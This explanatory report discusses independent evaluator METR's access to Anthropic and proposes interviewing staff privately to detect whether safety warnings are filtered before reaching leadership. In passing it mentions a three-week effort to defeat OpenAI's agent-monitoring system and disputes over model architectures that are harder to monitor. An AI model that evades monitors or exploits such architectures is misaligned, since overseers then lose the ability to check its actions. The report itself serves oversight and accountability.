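Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, METR listed what independent investigators would need, including the ability to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 14 October, seven weeks after publishing its findings on OpenAI, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety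 push*.

Private interviews would be the biggest improvement for detecting filtering. METR interviewed key Anthropic employees when it reviewed the company's 2025 pilot risk report, but those interviews helped it check technical claims. An employee who has been told to drop a concern is unlikely to mention it in a meeting arranged by the company. Interviewers would need to keep private who asked to talk as well as what they said, because after the October dismissals even a calendar entry could worry people.

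Anthropic announced much more generous terms the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

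The remaining exclusions could still hide a concern. METR may not see legally privileged information, a restriction that also blocked the inspector general at Hanford. It also may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep architectures secret, but one of the main safety disputes of 2026 was about architectures that make models harder to monitor. If an Anthropic researcher raised that concern, METR might be able to confirm that it reached Amodei, but not that the version he received was technically accurate.

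Access also does not mean that anyone will study filtering. The autumn 2026 publications that METR lists include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report and a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which are about models and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute grades companies as a whole, but its July 2026 grades are based largely on public documents and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies did not answer its questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

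In a small first study of filtering, the six METR employees could, with Anthropic's permission, pick ten technical warnings from the past year, ask each author privately what they had meant, and compare the answers with what Amodei and the board received.
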